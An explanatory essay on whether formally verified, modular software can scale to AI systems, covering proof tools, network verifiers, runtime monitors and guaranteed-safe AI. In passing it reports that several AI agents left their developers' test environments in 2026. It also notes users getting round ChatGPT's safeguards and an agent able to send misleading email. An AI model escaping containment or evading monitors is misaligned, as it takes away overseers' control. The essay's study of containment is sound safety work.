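# Can modular, formally specified software be built at the scale safety-critical AI systems need?

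## What formally specified, modular software is, and why AI safety asks for it

Formally specified software comes with a *formal specification*, a statement in mathematical logic of what the program must or must not do. Most software is instead described in ordinary language, with many gaps. Because a formal specification is mathematical, people can try to prove that the program meets it, and a computer can check each step of the proof. This is called *formal verification*. Software is modular if its designers have divided it into *modules*, parts that the rest of the system can use only through a stated interface.

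Engineers apply formal verification mainly where a failure would kill people or cost a fortune, such as in flight controls, railway signalling and cryptography, and usually to one part of a larger system. Modern AI systems are large, and at their centre is a *learned component*, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written code. Engineers in those other fields rarely had to deal with such components. A great deal of ordinary code runs the network, connects it to tools and limits what it can reach. Some AI safety researchers want proofs about the ordinary code, and some want proofs about the whole system. Whether either is feasible depends on how well verification methods scale.

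### One small function

An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It reads files, runs programs, looks at the results and continues. Suppose an agent is tidying some notes, and its operator wants it to write only inside the folder /agent/work. A short function grants or refuses each write request. The function treats a path as a list of names, so /agent/work/notes.txt becomes "agent", "work", "notes.txt".

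```
may_write(folder, target):
    if length(target) <= length(folder): return False
    i = 0
    while i < length(folder):
        if target[i] != folder[i]: return False
        i = i + 1
    return True
```

The specification has a *precondition*, which must hold when other code calls the function, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when the function returns.

- Precondition: neither list contains the name "..", which is shorthand for "go up one folder".
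- Postcondition: the result is True exactly when real(target) is longer than folder, and real(target)[k] = folder[k] for every k from 0 to length(folder) − 1.

Here real(target) is the path left after resolving every "..". The function must grant the request if the file is inside the folder and refuse it otherwise. A proof that it does so would establish *functional correctness*, meaning that a program's results match its specification for every permitted input. One could also prove a weaker property, such as that the function never reads past the end of a list. People call both results "verified", so it is worth asking which property was proved.

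Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes the loop as "while i < length(folder) − 1", which stops one name too early. A tester tries /agent/work/notes.txt, which the function correctly grants, and /home/anna/payroll.csv, which it correctly refuses because "home" differs from "agent". Both tests pass. But the function also grants /agent/keys/secret.txt, because it compares only the first names, which are both "agent". More tests might have caught this, but the number of possible paths is unlimited, so testers can only try some of them.

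A proof covers all of them at once. *Formal Methods*, an introduction by Galois, a company that does this work commercially, compares it to the Pythagorean theorem, which people proved without measuring triangles. For the correct version of the function, the proof starts with the precondition, which rules out "..", so real(target) is the same as target. The proof then uses a *loop invariant*, a claim that holds each time the program reaches the "while" line. Here, the claim is that the names before position i all match.

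- At the start i is 0. There are no names before position 0, so the claim holds.
- If the claim holds at some i and the program goes once round the loop without returning, then the names at position i matched too. So the claim holds for i + 1.
- The program returns True only once i has reached length(folder). By then the claim covers every name in folder, and the opening line has already made sure that target is longer. That is the postcondition.
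- The program returns False only if target is too short or two names differ, and in either case the postcondition calls for False.

The loop also ends, because i grows by one each time and has an upper limit. The argument doesn't rely on any particular path. For the faulty version, the same argument fails at the third step, because the loop stops when i is length(folder) − 1 and the claim doesn't cover the last name, which is the one the bug skips.

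The halting problem is mostly irrelevant here, though people sometimes cite it to argue that all this is impossible in general. It is true that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The usual answer, given in a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. Engineers can write their own programs so that proofs about them are possible. The counter i above is a very modest example, as anyone can see that the loop stops. This approach has much less to offer for code already written in another way.

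### Who does what: the person and the machine

A person working on paper can get a step like the third one wrong and never notice, so people who verify software leave the checking to tools. These tools fall into two broad families.

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program that checks every step of a proof a person writes in it. For the file function, the person would describe the code inside the proof assistant, state the postcondition as a theorem, propose the loop invariant and prove each case. The proof assistant can fill in routine steps, but its essential part is the *proof checker*, the small component that accepts or rejects a proof.

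In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone can read, so trust in it depended largely on Lean's small proof checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written this checker several times in different languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The groups behind Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers and, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports, certified "both the statement and the proof" about a day later. The statement had to be checked separately because a proof checker will accept a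 valid proof of the wrong theorem.

With an *automated verifier*, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, the person writes the precondition, the postcondition and usually the loop invariant into the code as annotations. The tool turns the annotated code into a set of logical conditions, roughly the bullet points above plus some extra ones, such as whether target[i] always exists. It then passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a proof of each condition without help. On a function this small, the person may have nothing more to do, but on harder code the solver fails to prove some conditions. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes how he handles this in SPARK. He finds the unproved conditions, gives the solver more time and, where that is not enough, adds assertions, which are intermediate facts the solver can use in the proof. An unproved condition may mean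 that the code is wrong, or that the code is right but the solver needs more time or more assertions.

Galois rates code contracts of this kind as much easier for a programmer to learn than Rocq or Isabelle, and puts theorem proving at the difficult end of its scale. It also tells potential customers that verifying an entire large system would be "untenable". This warning is more credible because Galois sells verification and has no commercial reason to give it.

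Researchers in this field often use two measures of effort. The *proof-to-code ratio* is the number of lines of proof divided by the number of lines of verified program. If the seven-line function above took 21 lines of proof, its ratio would be 3. A *person-year* is the work one person does in a year, so five people working for four years put in twenty person-years.

Whichever tool people use, a proof depends on the correctness of some things it does not cover, which together are called the *trusted base*. This includes the specification, which may contain a mistake; the processor, which may not match its mathematical description; and the proof checker, which may have a bug.

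### Modules and contracts

Engineers can hope to verify a large system only by dividing it into parts, rather than writing one long proof. The file function illustrates how this division works.

A module called the gate combines may_write with the code that writes the files. It exposes one operation to the rest of the system, save(target, text). The gate has a *contract*, which states what the module may assume about its callers and surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The gate assumes that target contains no ".." and that the folder contains no links (entries that look like ordinary files but lead elsewhere on the disk). In return, it guarantees that save never changes a file outside the folder.

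The agent can request any path, including one that contains "..". So a second module, the cleaner, takes the agent's raw text and either returns a list of names without ".." or rejects the request. The cleaner guarantees what the gate assumes about its callers. Anyone who has proved both contracts can conclude from the contracts alone that, as long as there are no links, no request the agent sends through the two modules will change a file outside the folder. If a programmer later rewrites the cleaner, only the cleaner needs a new proof. Ideally, the effort grows with the number of modules rather than the number of ways their lines of code could interact.

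The conclusion holds only for requests that go through the gate. If the agent also has a command line that can write directly to the disk, it can delete the payroll file even though both proofs remain valid. On most computers, the operating system enforces the boundaries between modules, which is one reason verified operating systems matter so much in this field.

The gate's guarantee is a short sentence, but real code for writing files has to handle full disks, interrupted writes and error codes. *Refinement* connects the two. A detailed program refines a simpler description when the description allows everything the program can do. For example, the description might be "each save either replaces one file inside the folder or changes nothing". If the disk fills up halfway through a save and the program leaves half a file behind, the description does not allow that, so the program is not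 a refinement. Galois gives a railway example in which engineers start from the rule that only one train may be on a track at a time and refine it into interlocks, signals and movement logic, proving at each step that the rule still holds.

### The case for building AI this way

The proposal to apply this to AI is more than ten years old. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out an agenda, drawn up with input from a 2015 conference on the future of AI, that became the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They held that it should be possible to build AI systems on "verified substrates", lower layers of software that have already been formally verified, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. They also wanted to verify the design of the AI system itself. If an agent consists of separate modules (a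 predictive model, an estimate of the current state, a policy for choosing actions, a learning element), guarantees about the modules could be combined, following the connections between them, into guarantees about the whole agent.

Verifying the lower layers is like verifying the gate and the cleaner, on a larger scale. Verifying the agent is harder, for reasons that Russell and colleagues acknowledged. A robot acts in surroundings that its designers know only in part, whereas conventional software runs on a machine whose behaviour they know. For learned components, the available theory gave guarantees mostly in unrealistic settings and required prohibitively many examples. The cleaner's contract is easy to write, but it is unclear what a contract for a predictive model would look like or who could prove it. Even the paper's long-term hope, that very large systems could have certain kinds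 of safety guarantee, depends on researchers coming to understand how properties of components extend to entire systems.

The paper also distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validity*, which is whether a system that meets its specification is free of unwanted behaviour. Russell and colleagues write the result of a verification as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm if its environment violates φ or if ψ fails to rule out unwanted behaviour.

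The assumption φ may be false. In the file example, somebody creates a link inside /agent/work that leads to the payroll file, and the agent overwrites the payroll even though the gate's proof is valid. The requirement ψ may also be wrong. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that empties its container on the floor to clean up the same dirt again, because it was told to clean up as much dirt as possible when it should have been told to keep the floor clean.

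Mistakes of this sort also occur outside robotics. A teaching example from Galois is a function for a nuclear reactor that should detect temperatures outside a safe range. Its code and its contract both accept every reading below 2,200 degrees, so a broken sensor that reports minus 40,000 degrees counts as in range. A tool can prove that the code and the contract agree for every possible input, but the proof doesn't reveal the mistake because both contain it. A further proof can't establish that the specification is desirable, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Russell and colleagues add that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

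Ten years after that conference, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) still included the idea. This statement of research priorities, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists "compositional verification" among the routes to AI that is safe by design. Researchers would build systems from smaller verified components and create chains of verification from the hardware level upward. (The statement uses "validation" for the question that Russell and colleagues call validity.) Russell and Tegmark both sat on its planning committee, so the two documents share contributors and are not independent endorsements of the idea.

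The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is more reserved. It keeps the smaller verified components but drops the chain from the hardware upward, and it describes current methods as neither common nor practical for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Both editions state that nobody can yet use these techniques to give strong assurances about how such systems behave. They propose proving properties of things more like the file gate: code that an AI has written, the scaffolding around a model, and the measures that contain it.

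The pressure to do so has since grown. The 2026 edition reports that new AI capabilities have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. If a tester missed /agent/keys, the mistake might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an attacker with a program that tries path after path will probably find it. AI may also do the work of writing the proofs. The British research agency ARIA has built a programme on that possibility, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets the goal of expanding the "speed, scale, and scope" of formal verification far beyond what is possible today. Metz's *Cyber Defence* reports on start-ups that hope to verify in hours or days what takes experts years by hand, though a person must still write the specification before the AI can start.

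## Deciding which parts of an AI system to verify

Even if AI makes proofs easy to produce, somebody has to decide what to prove. The function in the file example has seven lines, but the computer that runs the agent also has an operating system, drivers, a deep-learning framework and the language model. A mistake in the operating system could expose the payroll file even if the function is correct. The choice of what to prove determines how big the job is and how useful the finished proof is.

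### What a deployed system contains

| Part | What it does for the note-tidying agent | Order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Runs every program and stores the files | Tens of millions of lines for Linux, most of them drivers |
| Isolation layer | Keeps the agent's programs away from the rest of the machine | About ten thousand lines for a minimal operating-system kernel such as seL4, far more for general-purpose products |
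| Access control | Grants or refuses each write request | Seven lines for may_write, more with many users and rules |
| Network gateway | Decides which outside addresses the agent can reach | Grows with the number of protocols it handles |
| Training and inference software | Trains the network, then runs it | Over a million lines for PyTorch, a widely used framework |
| Accelerator drivers and libraries | Do the arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs) | Partly closed source, so outsiders cannot count it all |
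| Learned component | Chooses which notes to move and what to write | A hundred billion parameters or more in a large language model |

These counts are only orders of magnitude, because they change with the version and with whether one includes drivers for hardware that the machine doesn't have. The learned component needs a different unit. A few hundred lines of code can define a large language model, but its behaviour comes from its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody wrote down what they should do together.

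One possible target is a *confining core*, made up of the isolation layer, the access control and the gateway. The property to prove would be that none of the agent's programs can write outside its folder or contact an address that is not on an approved list. Careful design might keep such a core to tens of thousands of lines of code. Once proved, the property would hold even if everything outside the core, including the language model, had errors. Such a core would already have a practical use, because in 2026 several AI agents left the environments in which their developers were testing them.

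A more ambitious target is the whole *conventional stack*, meaning all the ordinary software in the table. That is about a thousand times as much code. The property to verify might be functional correctness or something weaker, such as the absence of memory errors.

The remaining target is the *network's behaviour*, meaning whether the language model's outputs are correct, or at least harmless. This is what most people mean when they ask whether an AI system is safe. It is also the only target where the main difficulty is stating what to prove.

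### Proofs about the software that trains and runs networks

In the conventional stack, training software is a good candidate for proof because its mistakes are hard to see. Suppose a network has a single parameter w and predicts w·x. For an example with x = 2 and correct answer 5, its error, called the *loss*, is (2w − 5)². At w = 3 the prediction is 6 and the loss is 1. The *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with w, is 2·(6 − 5)·2 = 4, and training moves w a small step in the opposite direction.

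If a programmer forgets the last factor, the program computes 2 instead of 4. But w still moves in the right direction and the loss still falls, only more slowly. In a network with billions of parameters, such a bug might make the model slightly worse, and nobody would have a particular reason to suspect the code.

In 2017 Selsam, Liang and Dill addressed this problem with Certigrad, a training system written in the proof assistant Lean. They proved that the gradients it computes are correct on average, which is the right requirement when training involves random sampling.

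In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) cover much more of a modern framework. They represent a network as a graph whose nodes are basic operations, such as matrix multiplication. They prove that if the derivative rule for each operation is correct, the backward pass computes the correct derivative for any properly formed graph of those operations. The proof is modular, as with the gate and the cleaner. Somebody who adds an operation only has to prove that its derivative rule is correct, and the general theorem then covers every network that uses it.

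The system also makes the dimensions of each array part of its type, so if a network's layers don't fit together, Lean rejects it before anyone runs it. Many bugs in deep-learning code are ordinary mistakes of this kind, such as wrong dimensions, wrong padding or a mask applied to the wrong positions.

George and colleagues are mainly concerned with the gap between the network people analyse and the network they run. Engineers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to another format and give the exported copy to a verification tool. If the export changes the padding convention, the tool may produce a valid proof about a different network from the one that runs. TorchLean uses the same graph to run, differentiate and verify the network. Outside tools can still search for proofs, but Lean checks their results against that graph.

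Arithmetic causes a similar gap, because most proofs about networks assume real numbers, whereas computers round. Researchers have shown that rounding errors can break a robustness claim that holds in exact arithmetic. TorchLean includes a model of rounding, and *FloatLib* (2026) provides verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean.

TorchLean's proofs do not cover the fast GPU routines it can call. It treats these routines as an unverified outside interface, so they belong to the trusted base. Any large model depends on such routines for nearly all of its arithmetic. Verifying them too would show only that the computer trains and runs the network as defined, and a network can learn to misread a road sign even when every gradient is computed correctly.

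### Why nobody can write the network's specification

Engineers need three inputs to verify a system: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E and a property Φ. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) examine how each input is affected when the system learns from data, and identify five challenges.

- The environment may be impossible even to list. For a car in rush-hour traffic, nobody can name every relevant variable. The traditional remedy is to allow for every conceivable behaviour, but this produces so many false alarms that the results are useless.
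- The property may have no definition. There is no formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian".
- The system is difficult to model, because a network has a vast number of parameters and may change as it continues to learn.
- The tools that search for proofs mostly answer yes-or-no questions, while the questions about such a system often involve probabilities and degrees.
- Engineers lack a method for designing learning systems that are correct from the outset, including a theory of how to combine learned and ordinary components.

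The missing definition is the hardest of these problems to solve, because faster computers would not help. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and somebody would have to state in logic which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian. If anyone could do that, there would have been little reason to train a network. For a language model, the property would be something like harmlessness, which is even harder to define because the harm a sentence does depends on who reads it and what they do next.

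Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour is limited in principle as well as in practice. Part of the argument is that when a system checks the meaning of its own output, even simplified forms of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But this describes the worst case, and tools settle thousands of verification problems for ordinary networks every year even though those problems are NP-complete too. Young's point about specifications seems harder to overcome than the one about computing time.

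### What network verifiers can prove

Researchers have responded by proving properties they can define. The most common is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified picture x if it gives the same answer for every picture x′ in which no pixel value differs from that in x by more than a small number ε. This property requires no definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled x. But it implies nothing about pictures that are not nearly identical to x.

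A *network verifier* takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every permitted input or to find a *counterexample*, a permitted input that breaks it. A tiny network shows how the leading tools work. It has one input x and two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' values, and the condition to check is that this output is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1.

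- The tool first pushes the whole range through the network. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't settle the claim. The calculation has ignored the fact that the two neurons can never both be positive.
- The tool then splits the range at 0. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 1. The other half works the same way, and the claim is proved.

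Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good tools rule out most of these in bulk, but verification still gets much harder as networks grow, because each added neuron can double the number of combinations.

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared these tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools and describes 3,618 problems in 30 sets. The table shows some of the networks, including the largest.

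| Problem set | Task | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences already turned into numbers | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generating images of a road | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
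| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,528 |

A network's parameter count is little evidence of how large a verification problem is unless we also know how many inputs can vary. VGGNet16, one of the networks in the problem set, has 138 million parameters, but its problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The image generators in cGAN are also large, but they take only five numbers as input.

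The ViT row is more informative about language models, which are also transformers. The networks' designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The two networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the permitted change to each pixel value is 1/255, a single step of brightness. A language model with a hundred billion parameters is over a million times as large as these networks.

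Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,082. There are many counterexamples partly because some organisers of problem sets deliberately keep false properties in to catch tools that claim to have proved them.

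Three of the seven tools in 2025 gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One gave 55 such answers, another 5 and the third 2. The tool with 55 uses a disclosed sampling method that can report a property as proved when it isn't. The organisers also found that rounding could make the same counterexample produce different outputs on different hardware, so they rewrote the rules for 2026. A network verifier is itself a complicated program, and it is part of the trusted base unless something like TorchLean checks its results. The runner-up in 2026 was built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

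ACAS Xu is the most encouraging case. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so a property can cover a whole range of flight situations instead of only small changes to one photograph. When researchers first tried to verify it, single proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

SafeNLP comes closest to a proof about harmlessness, but it covers little. One of its two networks recognises when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. The designers took each such question, produced many variants with the same meaning and had a language model turn them all into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists, and the property is that the network recognises every point in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and the property does not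 apply to a new wording that the model places outside the box.

All of these properties concern one pass through the network. In a real machine, the network's output changes the surroundings, which change the next input. A sister competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks that control a physical system in such a loop (Sasaki, 2026). In 2026, that category had four participating tools and twelve benchmark problems.

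### Putting a verified monitor around an unverified controller

When the network is too hard to specify, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system around it. For example, engineers can easily write "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" in mathematics, without referring to pictures or pedestrians.

*Runtime assurance* can enforce such a property without proving anything about the network. It uses three modules. An unverified controller, perhaps a neural network, is normally in control. A verified fallback can take a simple, safe action such as braking. A verified monitor checks the situation at regular intervals and selects which of the two is in control.

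The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onward. The monitor may leave the unverified controller in charge only if, whatever that controller does before the next check, the system will stay safe until then and be in a recoverable state at that check. Otherwise, the monitor must switch to the fallback immediately. The argument that this works has the same form as the loop invariant argument for the file function.

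- The system starts in a recoverable state.
- If the state is recoverable at one check and the monitor leaves the controller in charge, the monitor's test ensures that the state is recoverable at the next check as well.
- If the monitor switches, it does so from a recoverable state, so the fallback keeps the system safe.

For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the monitor checks every T = 0.5 seconds. The car can accelerate by at most a = 2 m/s² and, in the fallback, brakes at b = 5 m/s² with no delay. In the worst case, the unverified controller accelerates at the maximum rate until the next check, so the car covers vT + ½aT² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / (2·5) = 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor may therefore leave the controller in charge only if the obstacle is more than 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres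 away.

The monitor has to check whether the car will still be able to stop at the next check, since by then it can't undo what the controller has done. Suppose it checked only whether the car could stop now. A car at 20 m/s can stop in 20² / 10 = 40 metres, so the monitor would let the controller continue at 45 metres from an obstacle. If the controller then accelerates, the car is 34.75 metres from the obstacle at the next check, travelling at 21 m/s. Even braking as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

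The method's great attraction is that the proof holds for any controller, however large. But the guarantee holds only if the numbers assumed in the proof are right. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², a car that the monitor allowed to continue at just over 54.35 metres could hit the obstacle at about 53 km/h, even with no error in the proof. Putting 2.5 into the formula raises the limit to 98.45 metres, but the car would then brake on dry roads long before it needed to. If engineers assume the worst about everything, the fallback does most of the driving. Seshia and colleagues propose working out the assumptions behind the guarantee and having the system check them while it runs, but they report that this is feasible so far only in simple cases.

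The monitor also has to know the distance. If a neural network estimates it from camera images, the proof again depends on an unverified component. A radar whose maker can state its maximum error is a better choice, because the engineer can add that error to the 54.35 metres.

The pattern is often simpler for software agents. The file gate is a monitor whose fallback is to refuse the request, which leaves every file unchanged and involves no physics. But refusing isn't always safe. If an agent in a waterworks has switched off one pump and the monitor blocks its request to start the next, the town has no water. Somebody has to design and verify a fallback for that situation, and the design has to account for how the pumps work.

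### Guaranteed-safe AI

A group of researchers wants to extend this reasoning to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers equip a system with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
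- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification as far as the world model goes.

In the braking example, the world model consists of the two formulas for distance and speed and the limits a and b. The safety specification is that the car never touches the obstacle, and the proof is the three-step argument above. A proof needs a world model to go beyond a network's outputs. Without one, we can prove that a controller sends the signal "brake", but not that the car stops.

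The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification, rather than a proof that it never will. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable. The demanding condition is that the world model should cover all future effects of the system that matter to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible.

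They argue that testing alone can't give comparable confidence. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite bridge failures. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, compared with under 0.4 per cent per decade today, and they attribute the improvement to better theory. This is a fair argument for theory, but less clearly one for proof, because engineers calculate loads with models they know to be approximate and then add a margin.

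ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) describes the broadest version of this ambition. It predicts that people will eventually model the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on, in a form humans can inspect. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows a technical way to make powerful AI systems interact with the world as intended.

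### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

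Dickson also doesn't think better world models will close the gap any time soon. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict its effect on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately minimal cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's state, and scientists at Google took years to map about a millionth of one brain. Dickson expects, at best, the kind of estimates that engineers already make.

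A commenter on the post replies that this objection applies to a stronger claim than the proposals make. Some of their examples are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens. A program can compare a sequence with a list without predicting its effects on the body, so the proof is again about symbols. It offers no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

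Steve Omohundro, a contributor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* whose work Dickson criticises, extends the usual answer to the halting problem from software to physical systems. He says engineers should design these systems so that proofs about them are possible. Chip designers already do this by following rules that keep their circuits within the range where simple models are accurate. He also describes a gatekeeper arrangement in which an untrusted AI submits a design with a proof that the design meets stated goals, and a small trusted program checks the proof before anyone uses the design.

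Two of Omohundro's other arguments are weaker. He holds that physicists have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary experience. Even if they do, nobody can calculate the course of an infection from particle physics, and Dickson's complaint was about computing power and data as much as about laws. Omohundro also appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem to claim that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. The theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from the chosen axioms, and some true statements about programs may not follow from them. The advice about design, however, does not depend on the theorem.

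Another commenter asked Omohundro whether he thought one could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro replied that he was concerned with protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. The two men therefore disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests, and the three targets show where they still differ.

Dickson's objection is weak when applied to the confining core, because file paths, network addresses and access rights are already symbols. The main physical assumption is that the processor carries out its instructions as described. The core is also small enough for engineers to write from scratch with proofs in mind, as Omohundro recommends.

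The conventional stack consists of symbols too, so the obstacle there is practical. Almost nobody wrote those tens of millions of lines with proofs in mind, and Omohundro's advice amounts to replacing them. He expects the transition to be very difficult. It might look like TorchLean, which puts a new, verified description of the network on top of old, unverified GPU routines.

Dickson is largely right about the network's behaviour. A guarantee is possible when the specification is physical and narrow, as with the car, but it is conditional on a few numbers that people can measure. For harm to people in general, neither the specification nor the world model exists. One participant in the discussion gave a software example, asking how anyone could prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. The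 proof would have to include every other system the program might reach.

A gateway can stop the program from reaching that database if the database is not on the list of permitted addresses. If it is on the list, the requests go through and the gateway's proof remains valid. Similarly, an agent with permission to send email can send a misleading one. The confining core is the most feasible part to verify, but what it protects against depends on the lists and rules people give it, and they have to write those rules without leaving a gap like the one that exposed /agent/keys.

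## Writing the specification and testing whether it is the right one

A rule for a confining core starts as an ordinary sentence, such as "the agent may only write in its own folder". Turning it into logic involves choosing what kind of property to state, how much detail to include and what to assume about the surroundings.

### Choosing a property

The gate in the file example offers one operation, save(target, text). Several quite different properties of it are worth proving.

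| Property | What it means for save | What it costs to state | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of crashes | It never reads past the end of a list or stops with an unhandled error | Almost nothing, because the same statement fits nearly every program | It writes to the wrong file |
| Functional correctness | It puts the right text in the right file and changes nothing else | A description of every possible outcome | The agent learns something it should not |
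| Integrity | The agent cannot use it to change files outside the folder | One sentence, plus a list of who may change what | It refuses every request |
| Confidentiality | The agent learns nothing from it about files outside the folder | One sentence, but about pairs of runs | It loses the agent's notes |
| Progress | Every call eventually returns | One sentence, plus assumptions about the disk | It returns the wrong answer |

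*Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes the absence of crashes, hangs and memory errors as "implicit specifications", because people expect them of any program even if no document mentions them. Tools can look for these faults without knowing what the program is for. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program random inputs and reports every crash. Functional correctness is much more demanding. According to the paper, a complete specification often takes more code than the system itself, and checking that the specification is right can be almost as hard as checking the system's code.

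Confidentiality needs an unusual kind of statement, one that compares two runs of a program, because a single run can't show whether the agent has learned anything. Two computers might be identical except that one has a longer payroll file. Confidentiality holds if the agent always gets the same replies when it sends the same requests to both. But if the agent's folder and the payroll file share a disk, and the agent saves notes until the disk is full, the saves start to fail sooner on the computer with the longer file. The agent has then learned something about the payroll's size, even though every save was functionally correct. The designers would have to give the folder its own fixed amount of space before anyone could prove confidentiality.

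A postcondition only applies once a function returns, so showing that the function eventually returns requires a separate proof. For example, a version of `save` that runs forever satisfies any postcondition.

### Choosing the detail and the assumptions

If a specification treats a file as a name with some text attached, it is short and stays valid when the operator buys a new disk. But it can't describe a power cut that leaves half the text on the disk. A specification that describes disk blocks and the order in which the program writes them can rule out that damage, though somebody has to write, read and maintain the extra detail.

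*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal specifications, which relate only a function's input to its output. One example function sorts the elements of a list at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the rest where they are. Its specification requires the output to have the same elements as the input, with those at positions divisible by three in ascending order and the others unmoved. This specification allows any sorting method, but it doesn't cover crashes or memory use.

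Assumptions make a proof easier by leaving some of the work to others, usually the people who write the calling code. A task in *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easy they are to get slightly wrong. The function removes the element at position k from a list of n elements, counting from 0, so the right assumption, or precondition, is k < n. Writing k < n − 1 leaves no guarantee for removing the last element, while k < n + 1 requires the function to handle a request to remove an element that doesn't exist.

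### Three drafts of one rule

Suppose somebody writes a specification for save. Let before(f) be the contents of file f before the call and after(f) its contents afterwards, where "no such file" counts as a possible value. The precondition is that target contains no "..", the folder contains no links, and no other program writes to the disk during the call. The first draft of the postcondition is the guarantee that the gate has had so far:

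- after(f) = before(f) for every file f outside the folder.

A gate that refuses every request satisfies this draft specification. So does a gate that deletes all the agent's notes, because the draft doesn't mention files inside the folder. A specification is *incomplete* if it allows wrong results, and *vacuous* if it holds trivially, for example because a program that does nothing satisfies it. A tester can expose the vacuity by replacing the whole body of `save` with a line that refuses the request and running the verifier again. The proof still succeeds, so it never depended on `save` saving anything.

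Experts can miss this mistake. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. It should also have required the result to include every element that is in both lists.

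The second draft of the rule for save states what should happen to every file:

- If target is inside the folder, after(target) = text, and after(f) = before(f) for every other file f.
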